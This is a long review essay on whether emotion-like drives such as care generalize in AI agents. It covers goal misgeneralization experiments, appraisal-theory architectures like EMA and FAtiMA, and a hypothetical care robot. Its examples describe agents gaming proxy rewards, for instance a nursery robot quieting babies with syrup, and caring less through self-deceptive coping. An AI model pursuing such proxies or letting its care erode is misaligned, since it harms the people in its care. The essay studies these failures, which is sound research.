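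The same researchers tried choosing the training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the agent trains on them more often. They proved that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also stays within ε of the best score under any mix of those levels. Actual training methods fall short of this ideal but often did much better than training on random levels. The most advanced method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, provided it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests.

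The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that matter. This holds for the game, whose designers know where the cheese is, but not for the nursery robot, which the company rewards for silence. If the company searched for situations where the robot left babies crying unnecessarily, it would find the colicky baby, and more training on that case would favor giving the syrup.

### Which goals win

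Langosco and colleagues deliberately built the misleading clue into their levels. In a real system, nobody may know which of many possible goals the agent has learned. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the learned goal from the agent's training history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a color (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence, and many also had a worthless distractor in the maze. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some of which had a color or shape not used in training (one new color and two new shapes). They ran each pairing 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

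The agents usually preferred shape to color. They were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds, so the general preference for shape would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

Agents kept goals they had learned early in training. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds afterwards. An early goal could also interfere with learning a later one. In an agent that already sought red diamonds, training on red crosses mostly strengthened the attraction to red, and the agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. If this carries over to larger systems, a company that tries to instill care late in training should worry that it may develop only weakly when pursuing an older goal already earns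 most of the reward for caring.

Brown and Young's model describes how training on one object changes the value of another. In the simplest case, where the agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on a single goal *g*, the value of another object *x* is

V(x) = (1/τ) · (x · M g) / (g · M g)

Here *x* and *g* are lists of features, τ is a constant, and *M* is a table, estimated from the agents' choices, of how far training on one feature carries over to another. With the fitted table, an agent trained on a red cross would value a blue cross about 63% as much as a red cross, and a red ring about 25% as much. The formula doesn't include the designer's intention, so even if the designer meant "red", the agent would still prefer the blue cross to the red ring.

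The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear comparisons, or 79.03% when the researchers left out the possibility of reaching neither object. These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its predictions were almost as good for held-out agents. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% on the first measure, so the earlier history mattered. The order of the stages added little on average, since a version without it scored 87.10%.

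This is somewhat reassuring for designers, because if they can predict the wrong goal, they know which training cases to add. But the agents all used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, with at most two stages of training and only one run for each training history. Each object in the maze is defined by its color and shape, and nobody has a comparable list of features for human distress.

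### Care that reaches beyond its triggers

Defenders of emotion-like drives can reply that failure is a matter of degree, and that human care has generalized well. People love adopted children, jump into rivers to save strangers, and pay for surgery on their cats. If evolution selected for care because it helped people's own children and allies, all of these cases fall well outside the conditions that produced care.

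Whether a parental drive succeeds when it extends to unrelated young depends on the standard used. An adoptive parent is in much the same position as a reed warbler raising a cuckoo chick if the standard is genetic fitness, but the drive is working as well as anyone could ask if the standard is the child's welfare. People prefer the second standard partly because they have those drives. The designer of an artificial agent is in evolution's position and may not like where the agent's care ends up. A designer who wants an AI to care about all people would welcome care that spreads beyond its original targets, until the AI started putting the interests of other AIs first.

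Human care is also uneven. People may look away from suffering or fail to see the sufferer as a person at all. *Social drives 1* gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of failed sympathy. If Byrnes is right that sympathy extends to distant people because it responds to beliefs about them, an engineered drive that responds only to the sound of crying wouldn't extend to them in the same way.

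*Niceness is unnatural* doubts that an AI's kindness would extend to new cases the way a person's can. Someone who would save a drowning child in front of them but does nothing for distant ones may notice the inconsistency and decide to care about both. An AI whose kindness depended on a smiling person in front of its camera might notice a similar inconsistency and resolve it by discarding the kindness. The essay concedes that its specific examples are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind resolves its internal conflicts could produce large differences in behavior.

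In a comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment*, a reader traces human niceness to repeated dealings among neighbors with similar strategies, conditions that wouldn't hold between a powerful AI and people. This is a good reason not to expect kindness by default. The argument is weaker when a designer rewards kindness directly, because that kindness doesn't need to bring the AI any other benefit. The worry about reflection applies in both cases, because it concerns what happens after the agent has the drive.

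The human examples mainly weaken the premise that the drive pushes *hard* in the wrong direction. Sympathy often still helps someone when it responds to something other than its original triggers. Some failures are also milder than sedating a baby. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the possibility that powerful AI would "spoil" people into passivity. That would be harmful, but people might have time to notice and object. The human examples are much weaker evidence against the premise that capable agents find or create situations where the proxy no longer tracks the target, and the history of junk food supports that premise.

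The premise that training rarely separates the proxy from the goal is weaker in games, where experimenters can move the coin. Balogh's experiment also challenges the premise that such drives rely on a proxy. Balogh defines harm by what actually happens to the recipient, such as whether a thirsty person gets clean water in time, and blocks unacceptable actions however much reward they would bring. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh offers no guarantee outside the worlds specified in advance, and in those worlds the program always has access to the recipient's true condition. The nursery robot would need a way to sense how the baby is doing, which the company tried to provide by using crying as the signal.

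## The case that appraisal predicts how a drive generalizes

The company behind the nursery robot needed to know in advance when crying would stop being a good guide to how a baby was doing. A third view of emotion-like drives suggests a way to predict this. It holds that a drive generalizes as long as the agent can still estimate the quantities the drive depends on, and appraisal theory supplies a list of quantities to check. A fear of yellow warning signs should fail in a factory where the signs are blue, but a fear based on how likely the agent is to get hurt, and whether it could cope, should carry over to hazards nobody has seen before, provided the agent can still judge those two things. Hinton could then be right about some drives and the sceptics about others.

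This hypothesis combines ideas from several literatures, and no author seems to defend it whole. Its psychological premise comes from *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, by Gratch, Cheng and Marsella, which says that on a strict reading of appraisal theory, two situations produce the same emotion if and only if the person appraises them the same way, however different they look. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) apply appraisal to machines. They define three appraisals (goal relevance, goal conduciveness and power) in terms of the updates a reinforcement learning agent makes as it learns, so the definitions apply to any task such an agent can learn. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) offers a related idea, that emotions are abstract standards that help an agent move from one task to a quite different one.

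Among safety researchers, Byrnes comes closest to making this case. He argues in *Social drives 1* that a reward for sympathy has to depend on what the agent believes about a friend, not only on what it sees. But he works from neuroscience rather than appraisal theory, and he doesn't propose using appraisal variables to predict failures.

### A test of the premise in people

Gratch and his co-authors tested the premise with two games that look very different. In Battleship, 49 people called out grid squares to sink hidden ships. In MouseWars, 78 people rapidly pressed a key to improve their odds on a roulette wheel that moved a mouse toward their goal. The researchers secretly rigged both games so that every player took the lead and then fell back to a tie with the opponent. Players rated their hope and joy on a 100-point scale before the game, when ahead, and when tied again.

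Hope rose by about 10 points in Battleship and 8 in MouseWars when players took the lead, then fell by about 16 and 9 when they lost it. Joy followed much the same pattern. The premise implies that players should feel the same at the start and when level again, since the odds are even both times. Gratch and colleagues found no significant difference in either game. But in Battleship, hope was still 5.6 points lower than at the start, and in a study of 49 people, a real difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance.

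The players' appraisals changed too. In Battleship, they put their chance of winning at 62% at the start and 56% when the game was level again, while the importance they gave to winning rose from 59 to 75. The researchers suggest that these changes cancelled out. They tested only likelihood and importance, and accept that a simpler theory with just those two variables might explain the results. For an engineer, the experiment is mildly encouraging about the link from appraisal to emotion but less so about the link from facts to appraisal, since players misjudged their odds even though it was plain who was ahead.

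### Three steps from situation to action

An agent with a working drive estimates the appraisal variables, combines them into a motivational state, and turns that state into action. In symbols,

v = f(o, c),  m = g(v),  a = π(m, o)

where *o* is what the agent observes, *c* its concerns, *v* the list of appraisal values, *m* the motivational state and *a* the action. The psychologist Agnes Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, describes a similar chain in people. Theorists disagree about its middle. Some think the appraisals first form a pattern, such as danger, which sets off a particular emotion. Others think each appraisal shapes part of the response directly, and they allow personality and culture to alter every link. One person may need much more provocation than another before feeling any urge to act.

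The agent may go wrong at the start by misreading the situation. Moors points out that having little control over an event matters only if the person somehow detects it. A robot that misread the situation would look calm and competent as it walked past someone who was ill. An engineer who checked its estimate of that person's need would find it too low.

An example comes from a cooking game in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Some virtual chefs earned points for cooking, some for delivering dishes, and some for both. Researchers inferred each chef's rewards and then replaced one chef with an AI partner that optimized

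R = r̂_own + λ · r̂_teammate

Here *r̂* is an inferred reward and λ sets how altruistic the partner is. When the inference failed to separate the chefs' rewards properly, an altruistic partner could act against its teammate. Raising λ would only make the partner pursue the wrong reward more strongly. The researchers' own inference method avoided this problem even with less data.

The formula that combines the estimates may also be wrong, even when the estimates are right. Suppose a robot multiplies how much someone needs help by how well it can help. In training it could nearly always help, so the formula worked. Then it finds a man stuck under a wardrobe that it can't lift. It correctly rates his need at 1 and its ability to help at 0.05, multiplies them to get a motivation of 0.05, and goes back to vacuuming instead of fetching a nurse.

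Two terms in Byrnes's account of human sympathy could go wrong in this way. He proposes that sympathy is multiplied by how important a person seems, and that seeing them as an enemy flips its sign, so that their suffering feels good. An agent could misjudge whether someone is important or an enemy while reading their suffering correctly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a milder case, in which a personal assistant receives a critical work alert, a burst of messages about a school event and a health warning all at once. If it interrupts its user three times, it has noticed everything but failed to judge what matters. Ferreira proposes making appraisal part of deciding whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent, but the proposal is purely theoretical.

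In people, appraisals predict emotions, but only moderately well. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024) pooled 309 studies and found that 75.0% of the links theorists had predicted between specific appraisals and emotions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. At that strength, a single appraisal accounts for about 11% of the variation in an emotion. Several appraisals together should predict more, but psychologists have no precise formula for combining them that an engineer could copy.

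Finally, an agent can estimate need correctly and be strongly motivated, yet still choose a useless action. If most distress in training ended when the robot brought food, it may bring soup to someone who is choking. The CoinRun agent showed roughly this mismatch when its actor went straight past the wall its critic valued. Moors notes that a general tendency to withdraw in fear can lead to hiding, running, postponing or looking away, depending on the situation. An agent that has learned only to run can't act on that tendency in a locked room.

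If the drive was only a term in the reward, the agent may not go through all three steps once training ends, because it may have learned to act directly on what it sees.

### A care drive among stoic people

Suppose a company trains a robot in a care home where residents cry in 90% of the cases in which they need help. It then sells the robot to a home with more stoic residents, who cry in only 20% of such cases. If the robot's drive responds to crying, it will miss 10% of the cases in the first home and 80% in the second, even though it can reach a bedside as well as before.

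Now give the robot a drive that responds to *estimated need*, which it works out from crying, skipped meals and staying in bed. Assume that residents need help on 20% of its visits and that the signs occur at these rates:

| Sign | When the resident needs help | When the resident doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crying, first home | 90% | 10% |
| Crying, stoic home | 20% | 10% |
| Skipped meal, either home | 60% | 10% |
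| Staying in bed, either home | 60% | 20% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that the signs are independent of each other among residents who need help, and among those who don't. The robot can then start with the odds of need before it sees any signs, 20% to 80% or 1/4, and multiply them by one factor for each sign. A skipped meal is six times as common among residents who need help as among those who don't, so its factor is 6. The factor for staying in bed is 3.

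Suppose a stoic man has skipped lunch and stayed in bed, but isn't crying. Among stoic residents, 80% of those who need help are quiet, compared with 90% of those who don't, so his silence has a factor of 8/9 and means very little. A robot that learned from stoic residents would calculate

odds = 1/4 × 8/9 × 6 × 3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the agent goes to help him. An agent with a drive that responds only to crying would not have helped him.

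But suppose the robot learned to estimate need in the first home. There, only 10% of residents who need help are quiet, so silence has a factor of 1/9 and looks like strong evidence that all is well:

odds = 1/4 × 1/9 × 6 × 3 = 1/2

The robot now puts the probability at 33%. If it acts only above 50%, it leaves the man in bed. The company could lower the threshold to 30%, which would save him but not his neighbor. She has skipped lunch but is out of bed, and the robot puts her probability of needing help at 8%, when the correct figure is 40%.

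The hypothesis gives the company a forecast to check before it sells the robot. The second drive should cope with new wallpaper, unfamiliar furniture and night shifts, as long as none of them changes how the signs relate to need. It should fail with people who show need differently. The remedy is to train the estimator on such people, using an independent measure of their need, such as a nurse's examination. A handful of them may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in their games.

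A real empathy model has shown a comparable drop. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot and the reward model that taught it empathy by scoring its replies. The reward model was 93.30% accurate on replies like those in its training data and 69.00% on replies from a different language model. Switching language models is arguably a gentler change than moving to the stoic home, since only the source of the replies was new.

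### Explaining behavior after the fact

Saying that the robot ignored the man in bed because it "appraised his need as low" doesn't predict its behavior, because we could explain the opposite behavior the same way. If the robot had fussed over him, we could have said that it appraised his need as high.

Psychologists face the same problem. Moors acknowledges that researchers can't observe appraisal directly and have to infer it from people's responses. Most appraisal theorists also accept that other causes can produce parts of an emotion, so even a clear case of fear without appraisal wouldn't refute them. Some theorists have given up the causal claim and use appraisal only to describe which situations go with which emotions. The Oxford psychologist Brian Parkinson argues that people who assume appraisal drives every part of an emotion end up broadening the meaning of "appraisal" or narrowing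 the meaning of "emotion".

The objection is easier to answer for machines. An engineer can record the robot's estimate of need before it acts, set the estimate to 80% by hand, and see whether the robot turns around. If it doesn't, the estimate wasn't driving the behavior. This test is simple in a hand-written program. In a neural network, researchers first have to find where the network represents need. If they find five candidates, they may be tempted to pick the one that best matches what the agent did, so they would have to choose one and write down their prediction before they change the conditions.

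The hypothesis also has to claim more than that a drive works only while its inputs are accurate, which almost anyone would accept without any psychology. Appraisal theory adds the bolder claim that a few abstract variables are enough to predict behavior across very different situations. To support it, researchers would have to show that those variables predict behavior better than a simpler method does. Brown and Young, for example, used only color, shape and training history to predict which objects their maze agents would prefer.

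### Appraisals that are themselves learned

The care-home robot has only an estimate of need, which it learned from crying, meals and beds, and that estimate is also a proxy. So the sceptics' objection that drives respond to proxies still applies, even if a defender of appraisal replies that a good drive responds to need.

Even an appraisal with an exact definition can depend on learning. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) includes an appraisal called anticipation, which is high when a small neural network correctly predicts the agent's next reward. The network's predictions may become less accurate in a new environment, even though the definition stays the same. The three appraisals that Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen define have a similar weakness because they depend on what the agent has learned to expect.

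Appraisal-based drives therefore can't be guaranteed safe by design. A separate estimate of need is still useful, because engineers can compare it with a nurse's judgment without waiting for the robot to neglect someone. Some variables are also much easier to estimate than others. A robot can measure its distance from a person in almost any building, so a fear of collisions should generalize better than a drive to care, which requires the robot to work out how someone is doing.

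### Which concerns the agent has

Appraisal is always relative to an agent's concerns, so an accurate appraisal doesn't make the agent care about anyone. For example, a burglar may know as well as a night nurse which resident is too weak to call out, without caring about that resident.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two in simulations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each agent predicts what its partner will do and then weighs up the expected payoffs:

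value = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · partner's payoff

If *q* is the probability that the partner cooperates, it follows from these payoffs that an agent looking one round ahead should cooperate only when

λ > (1 + q) / 5

An agent with λ = 0 never meets this condition, however well it predicts its partner. In the simulations, agents that learned about their partners but gave them no weight cooperated barely more than agents with a fixed model of the partner, while the same learning combined with a high enough λ sustained cooperation. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a similar result in agents with bodily needs. These agents showed care only when their own drive included the partner's state, not when they could merely observe it.

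When the weight is too high, above λ = 0.4, an agent that follows the formula cooperates even with a partner who is certain to defect. Albarracin and colleagues also found that the more empathic agent in an unequal pair was open to systematic exploitation. The researchers set λ by hand. A company training a large model would find that harder, and it couldn't use appraisal theory to find out which concerns the training had produced.

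### Where the three views part

Supporters of care drives, sceptics and anyone who accepts the appraisal hypothesis would disagree about five questions that researchers can test.

1. Do the appraisals an agent computes stay accurate in new conditions? A sceptic expects them to decay like any other proxy. If they do, appraisal theory might still help to diagnose failures, but it would prevent few of them.
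2. Does learned behavior follow the drive when conditions change? The appraisal hypothesis fails if it doesn't. So does Hinton's proposal, since care that never reaches behavior protects nobody.
3. Do language models have a link from appraisal to action, or only words for both? Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude interprets emotional context to some extent, but they doubt that this reorganizes the model's processing as an emotion would.
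4. Do emotional states change what language models do? They might do so even when no appraisal produced them, as when researchers induce a state by steering. Anyone who wants to build in care needs such states to improve conduct reliably, while a sceptic would expect them to be hard to aim.
5. Do trained dispositions stay contained? A company that trains a model to be warm might also make it readier to agree with its users' mistakes. Supporters of care drives want some spread, from the people in the training data to everyone else, and have to explain why the unwanted kind wouldn't come with it. The appraisal hypothesis gives the least guidance here, because training can change many things in a model besides its appraisals.

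## What agents built on appraisal theory show

Some programs compute appraisals by explicit rules. They are useful for checking whether appraisals stay accurate in new conditions, because anyone can read the rules and see what information they need. One of the most detailed is EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation"), which simulates human emotion and draws on Lazarus's version of appraisal theory (Marsella and Gratch, *EMA*, 2009). Engineers have used the approach to run virtual people in social-skills training.

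### How EMA works

EMA starts with a model of the situation, which is a set of statements, such as "the umbrella is raised", about what has happened, what is true now and what might happen next. Actions connect these statements through their preconditions and effects, so the program can work out that raising an umbrella makes it possible to hit something with it. Statements also have a utility, which is how much the agent wants them to be true, and statements about the future have a probability.

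EMA then gives every statement an "appraisal frame", a set of appraisal variables that simple rules compute from the model. A statement is relevant if it matters to someone or affects something that does. It is controllable if the agent knows an action that could bring it about or block it. Other variables record whether the statement is desirable, likely or expected, who is responsible for it, and whether someone else could change it. EMA updates the frames whenever the model changes. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is always quick, and that slow emotional reactions come from the slower thinking that changes the model.

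The pattern in a frame determines the emotion:

| Appraisal | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable but not certain | Hope |
| Desirable and certain | Joy |
| Undesirable but not certain | Fear |
| Undesirable and certain | Sadness |
| Undesirable, someone else's doing, and at least partly controllable | Anger |
| Bad for someone else, and the agent's own doing | Guilt |

The emotion's strength depends on probability times utility, so a 50% chance of an injury with a utility of −10 produces a fear of 5. EMA also adds up the frames into a mood, which feeds back into each frame. An agent with several unrelated fears will therefore react more fearfully to the next thing that happens. How the agent copes depends on the strongest of the frames it has just used.

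### A pigeon in the studio

Marsella and Gratch were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through a window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella looked surprised and then afraid, backed away with the umbrella raised, and then moved forward to help the bird. The researchers encoded the scene in EMA, their computational model of appraisal.

At first, the agent's only goal is to play its part in the exercise. Then it hears a noise that no action in the model could have caused, so EMA produces surprise, and the agent copes by seeking information. It turns toward the sound and, 200 milliseconds later, perceives an approaching bird.

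Next, EMA adds a possible attack by the bird to the model. The attack could injure the agent, and the bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control. The result is fear, and the agent runs away. After 300 milliseconds, the agent is far enough away to swing the umbrella, which gives it more control, and fear changes to anger. The agent then plans to strike the bird and starts raising the umbrella.

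Then the bird gets stuck in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero, but the bird may be hurt. The agent rates that outcome as undesirable and has an action that would help, so it abandons the strike and aids the bird.

This flexibility makes appraisal attractive to designers. Once the model changed, the general rules led the agent to stop attacking birds stuck in someone's hair, without a rule written for that case.

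EMA got the last emotion wrong, though, labeling the agent's reaction to the bird's injury as anger when the real actor seemed concerned. Marsella and Gratch traced the mistake to a missing rule for emotions felt on someone else's behalf, and they propose adding one. The mistake didn't affect the agent's choice of action, because EMA chooses actions from the appraisals rather than the label. But a robot that used the label to set its facial expression might look angry while helping an injured bird.

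The designers also supplied a lot by hand. They wrote a rule for this scene that added the possible attack, and they specified that the agent dislikes injured birds, that running away avoids attacks, and how many milliseconds each action takes. They did all this after watching the video, and they acknowledge that other encodings were possible and that rival theories can fit the same reactions. The pigeon example therefore shows how appraisal could produce a known response, but it is no evidence that EMA would predict a new one.

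### FAtiMA and the designer's imagination

Another family of agents uses the OCC model, named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins. According to *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025), the model distinguishes emotions about events, about other people's actions and about objects. FAtiMA, an architecture built on OCC, grew out of FearNot!, a program in which children practice dealing with bullying by role-playing with virtual characters. Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues (2021) describe a later version of FAtiMA as a set of open-source tools.

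EMA's appraisal rules are general, so a designer who moves it to a new setting writes a new model of that setting. A FAtiMA designer writes more of the appraisals directly, as logical rules. *GRETA* (2025) describes a virtual agent that uses FAtiMA to decide whether to touch a person. The agent uses its rules to estimate its rapport with the person, choose what to communicate, and judge from the rapport whether touch would be acceptable. An engineer can read the rules to see exactly why the agent touched someone. But if the rules count smiling as rapport, the agent may touch a person who is smiling out of nervousness and doesn't want to be touched.

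*CHARET* (2021) notes that agents built on appraisal theory depend heavily on their designer's ability to imagine social situations. This weakens the hope that emotion-like drives will cover situations nobody imagined.

### When coping changes the agent instead of the world

Psychologists distinguish coping that tackles the problem from emotion-focused coping, which changes how the person thinks or feels about it. EMA includes both. Imagine a robot built like EMA that finds the man stuck under the wardrobe and can't lift it. These are some of the strategies it could use:

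| Strategy | What EMA changes | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking help | Forms an intention to get someone else to act | Call a nurse |
| Wishful thinking | Lowers the probability of a bad outcome | Decide he is probably fine |
| Distancing | Lowers the value of a threatened goal | Care less about freeing him |
| Suppressing information | Stops monitoring the problem | Stop checking on him |
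| Shifting responsibility | Moves the blame to someone else | Blame whoever installed the wardrobe |
| Resignation | Drops the intention to reach a goal | Go back to vacuuming |

Only calling a nurse helps the man. Suppose the robot puts the chance that he is badly hurt at 80% and assigns that outcome a utility of −10, so its distress is 8. Its distress falls to 4 whether it treats him and halves the actual danger or uses wishful thinking to halve its estimate. An engineer who monitored only the distress would see the same improvement in both cases.

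EMA selects most of these inward strategies when the agent has little control, which it estimates by searching the agent's model for a useful action. In an unfamiliar situation, that model may not contain one, so the agent will rate its control as low and become more likely to deceive itself or give up, even if a person nearby could see an obvious solution. For example, the robot will call a nurse only if its model includes nurses who can move wardrobes.

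An agent with EMA's coping deals with each failure to help by distancing, which makes it care a little less. Even if Hinton is right that a caring AI would refuse to delete its maternal instinct, this agent's care could fade without any such decision.

Marsella and Gratch included these strategies because people use them, and a realistic virtual sergeant should be able to make excuses. A safety engineer could delete wishful thinking from the program, but deleting resignation would be riskier, because an agent that can never abandon a hopeless goal may try increasingly drastic ways to reach it. An agent that learns its behavior could also develop something like wishful thinking without anyone having programmed it.

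### How well the models match people

Marsella and Gratch report that their EMA model had already matched what people said they would feel as an imagined situation slowly developed. Because of those tests, they also changed the model to make anger depend on control. In *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) made a more demanding comparison. They surveyed rival programs and found that the programs used contradictory formulas for how strong an emotion should be.

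EMA multiplies how much a person wants something by how likely it is. In general form,

intensity = a · Uᵖ · P^q + b

where *U* is the value of winning, *P* is the chance of winning (or of losing, for fear and sadness), and the other letters are constants to fit. Some programs add value and probability instead. Others replace *P* with the latest *change* in the chance of winning. Suppose Mary's chances rise from 50% to 75% and then to 85%. Multiplying by probability implies that her hope keeps growing, while the formula based on change implies that it weakens, because the second rise is smaller.

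The researchers analyzed data from 101 people who played Battleship for up to $10. Each opponent secretly worked with the researchers and used a hidden camera to control the hits and misses, so that 53 players won and 48 lost. Players rated their emotions at the start, when one side was clearly ahead, and at the end. The researchers checked how well each formula fitted the average ratings of players who cared more about winning and of those who cared less.

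The type of formula EMA uses fitted best, with an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.93 for hope, 0.92 for fear, 0.83 for sadness and 0.80 for joy. A formula that added value and probability fitted almost as well for joy, at 0.77, but much worse for fear, at 0.30. The formula based on change fitted worse than one that ignored both value and probability. Of the programs surveyed, only EMA and FearNot! were consistent with the results.

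These fits are impressive, but the researchers fitted the constants to the same averages they were explaining. They also used the players' own estimates of their chances, so the experiment tested the step from appraisal to emotion but not whether EMA could work out from a Battleship board who was winning.

The failure of the change formula may be the most useful result for a designer. The formula worked well in earlier experiments with simple gambles, where the outcome arrives all at once, but failed in a game that unfolds over time. A robot with that formula would be frightened while floodwater was rising and calm down once the water stopped at chest height.

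EMA's theory of coping fit the same players less well. As they fell behind, they valued winning less, as distancing predicts, and weaker evidence suggested that they also tried less hard. But losing players who badly wanted to win didn't overrate their chances, though EMA's account of wishful thinking implied they would. Instead, a stronger desire to win went with greater optimism among the winning players (a correlation of 0.46).

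When Gratch and colleagues later compared the games Battleship and MouseWars, they switched off coping in EMA because the model wasn't specific enough to predict the size of coping's effects. Players in both games came to care more about winning even after losing their lead, which is the opposite of distancing (caring less about a goal), although they could still win.

Of these tests, that experiment comes closest to a change of conditions. The researchers ran EMA on a simple coin-flipping game, in which the first player to get four heads wins, and used the results to predict correctly how hope and joy would rise and fall in the other two games. But they had chosen those games for sharing the coin game's structure, so the researchers, rather than EMA, had recognized that a sunk ship is like a coin landing on heads.

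Ferreira, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2013) built FAtiMA-style characters whose appraisals depend on social context and compared them with people. They reported that participants felt emotions very similar in type and intensity to those of the characters.

All these tests measure resemblance to people, which isn't the same as safety. A perfect copy of the winning Battleship players would be overconfident.

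### Situations nobody encoded

None of these experiments tested a program in a situation its designers hadn't encoded. EMA would handle such a situation poorly, because planning systems of its kind usually need a complete list of possible statements in advance. If a burning rag had come through the studio window instead of a pigeon, EMA would have registered the noise and turned toward it. But its model contained no statement about fire, so it would not have generated fear, and the agent would have gone back to its role-play.

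EMA also assumes that the agent knows everything about the present for certain. The agent can be unsure whether the bird will attack, but not whether the bird is already hurt. A care robot is unsure about the present much of the time.

Appraisal rules still apply in new conditions. They define fear as a response to an undesirable event that may or may not happen, whether the agent is in a studio, a hospital or a submarine. But the agent's model of the world goes out of date, and an agent with a bad model can calculate its appraisals correctly and still ignore a fire. With general rules, a designer doesn't have to write a separate fear for each hazard but still has to describe the hazards. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) raises a related concern about another emotion architecture, WASABI, which researchers have mainly validated with virtual characters in games.

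Explicit rules make failures easier to find. After the fire, an engineer could search the model for "smoke", find no rule for it, and add one. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, had to analyze their CoinRun agent's neural network to learn that it assigned high value to the wall.

### Letting a language model do the appraising

Language models are trained on text about fires, nurses and wardrobes, so they could supply this knowledge without anyone having to list it. In an early attempt, *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) gave a model OCC rules in plain English and asked it to apply them to short situations. The model predicted 10 of 12 emotions correctly. It missed disappointment and the despair of having a fear confirmed, both of which depend on comparing an outcome with what the person had expected.

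More recent systems divide the work in different ways. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), which simulates historical figures, a language model classifies what someone says to the agent, and ordinary code does the rest. The code measures pressure by averaging the impact of all the demands and threats, so adding trivial demands to a serious threat lowers the pressure. One threat with an impact of 0.9 produces a pressure of 0.9, but if the speaker adds two demands of 0.15 each, the pressure drops to 0.4. A designer can find this flaw by checking the arithmetic before the agent meets a manipulative user.

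*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) gives the language model a much larger role. Each member of a simulated crowd sends the model a description of what it sees and hears, and the model returns an updated emotion, a way of expressing it and a short private rationale. This replaces the hand-written rules that earlier simulations used to connect emotions with behavior. The rationale is easy to read, but it may not be what caused the response, whereas a hand-written rule would be.

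Speed is a problem too. When many agents shared a limited number of calls to the model, each updated its appraisal about every 3.5 seconds, whereas the actor with the umbrella went from surprise to helping the bird in 2.6 seconds. *Sentipolis* (2026) borrows EMA's combination of fast and slow thinking, but its fast updates happen only once per conversational turn. That is adequate for conversation but too slow for an emergency such as a child falling.

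*CPM-MultiAgent* (2026) tries to make a language model's appraisals more orderly. It simulates patients using four separate appraisers, based on Scherer's theory, for relevance, implications, coping potential and norms. The appraisers then review one another's answers for consistency. This could catch a patient who is both indifferent to a diagnosis and terrified by it, but it is less likely to catch an error that all the appraisers share. Errors can also spread between them, because the coping appraiser takes the relevance and implication judgments as inputs. If the system wrongly treats a symptom as unimportant, the later appraisals can be consistent with that mistake.

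How well these hybrids generalize depends on how accurately the language model appraises events, and its accuracy seems to vary by appraisal variable. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) compared GPT-4 with human readers at guessing how the writers of short texts had appraised events in their own lives. GPT-4 mostly matched the average reader, but some variables were hard for everyone to guess, and whether a writer could accept the consequences depended heavily on the individual. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT models agreed well with human appraisals but struggled to predict how people would cope. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that language models inferred emotions mainly from outcomes and fairness, and made little use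 of who was accountable.

Newer models may be better. *CAREBench* (2026) compared written explanations of appraisals using a measure of similarity in meaning. Claude's explanations scored within 0.01 of people's, but even the weakest model's came within 0.02, so the measure may be too coarse to detect important mistakes.

A system like EMA relies on the appraisals that language models judge poorly, accountability and coping potential. Accountability separates anger from sadness, and coping potential determines whether the agent acts on a problem or changes its beliefs to reduce its worry. If a language model overestimated the robot's control, the robot would try to lift a wardrobe it can't move. If the model underestimated that control, the robot would resort to wishful thinking even when a nurse in the next room could help.

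## What reinforcement learning agents with emotion-like rewards show

The programs in the last section apply their appraisal rules every time they act, but a reinforcement learning agent usually keeps only the behavior it learned from its reward. So even if the designer gets the formula for fear right, the agent may learn to avoid the wrong thing, or keep avoiding something after it stops being dangerous.

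In 2018 Moerland, Broekens and Jonker published a survey of emotional learning agents. Hari Prasad writes in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this earlier work mainly aimed to elicit emotions, deriving appraisals from signals such as the agent's errors in predicting reward. The agents' behavior matters more for safety than the emotions elicited in them.

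In most of the experiments below, researchers trained and tested their agents in the same environment. This can show that a drive works at all or that its formula has a flaw, but not whether learned behavior follows the drive when conditions change. Only a few researchers tested that, by changing something after the agent had learned.

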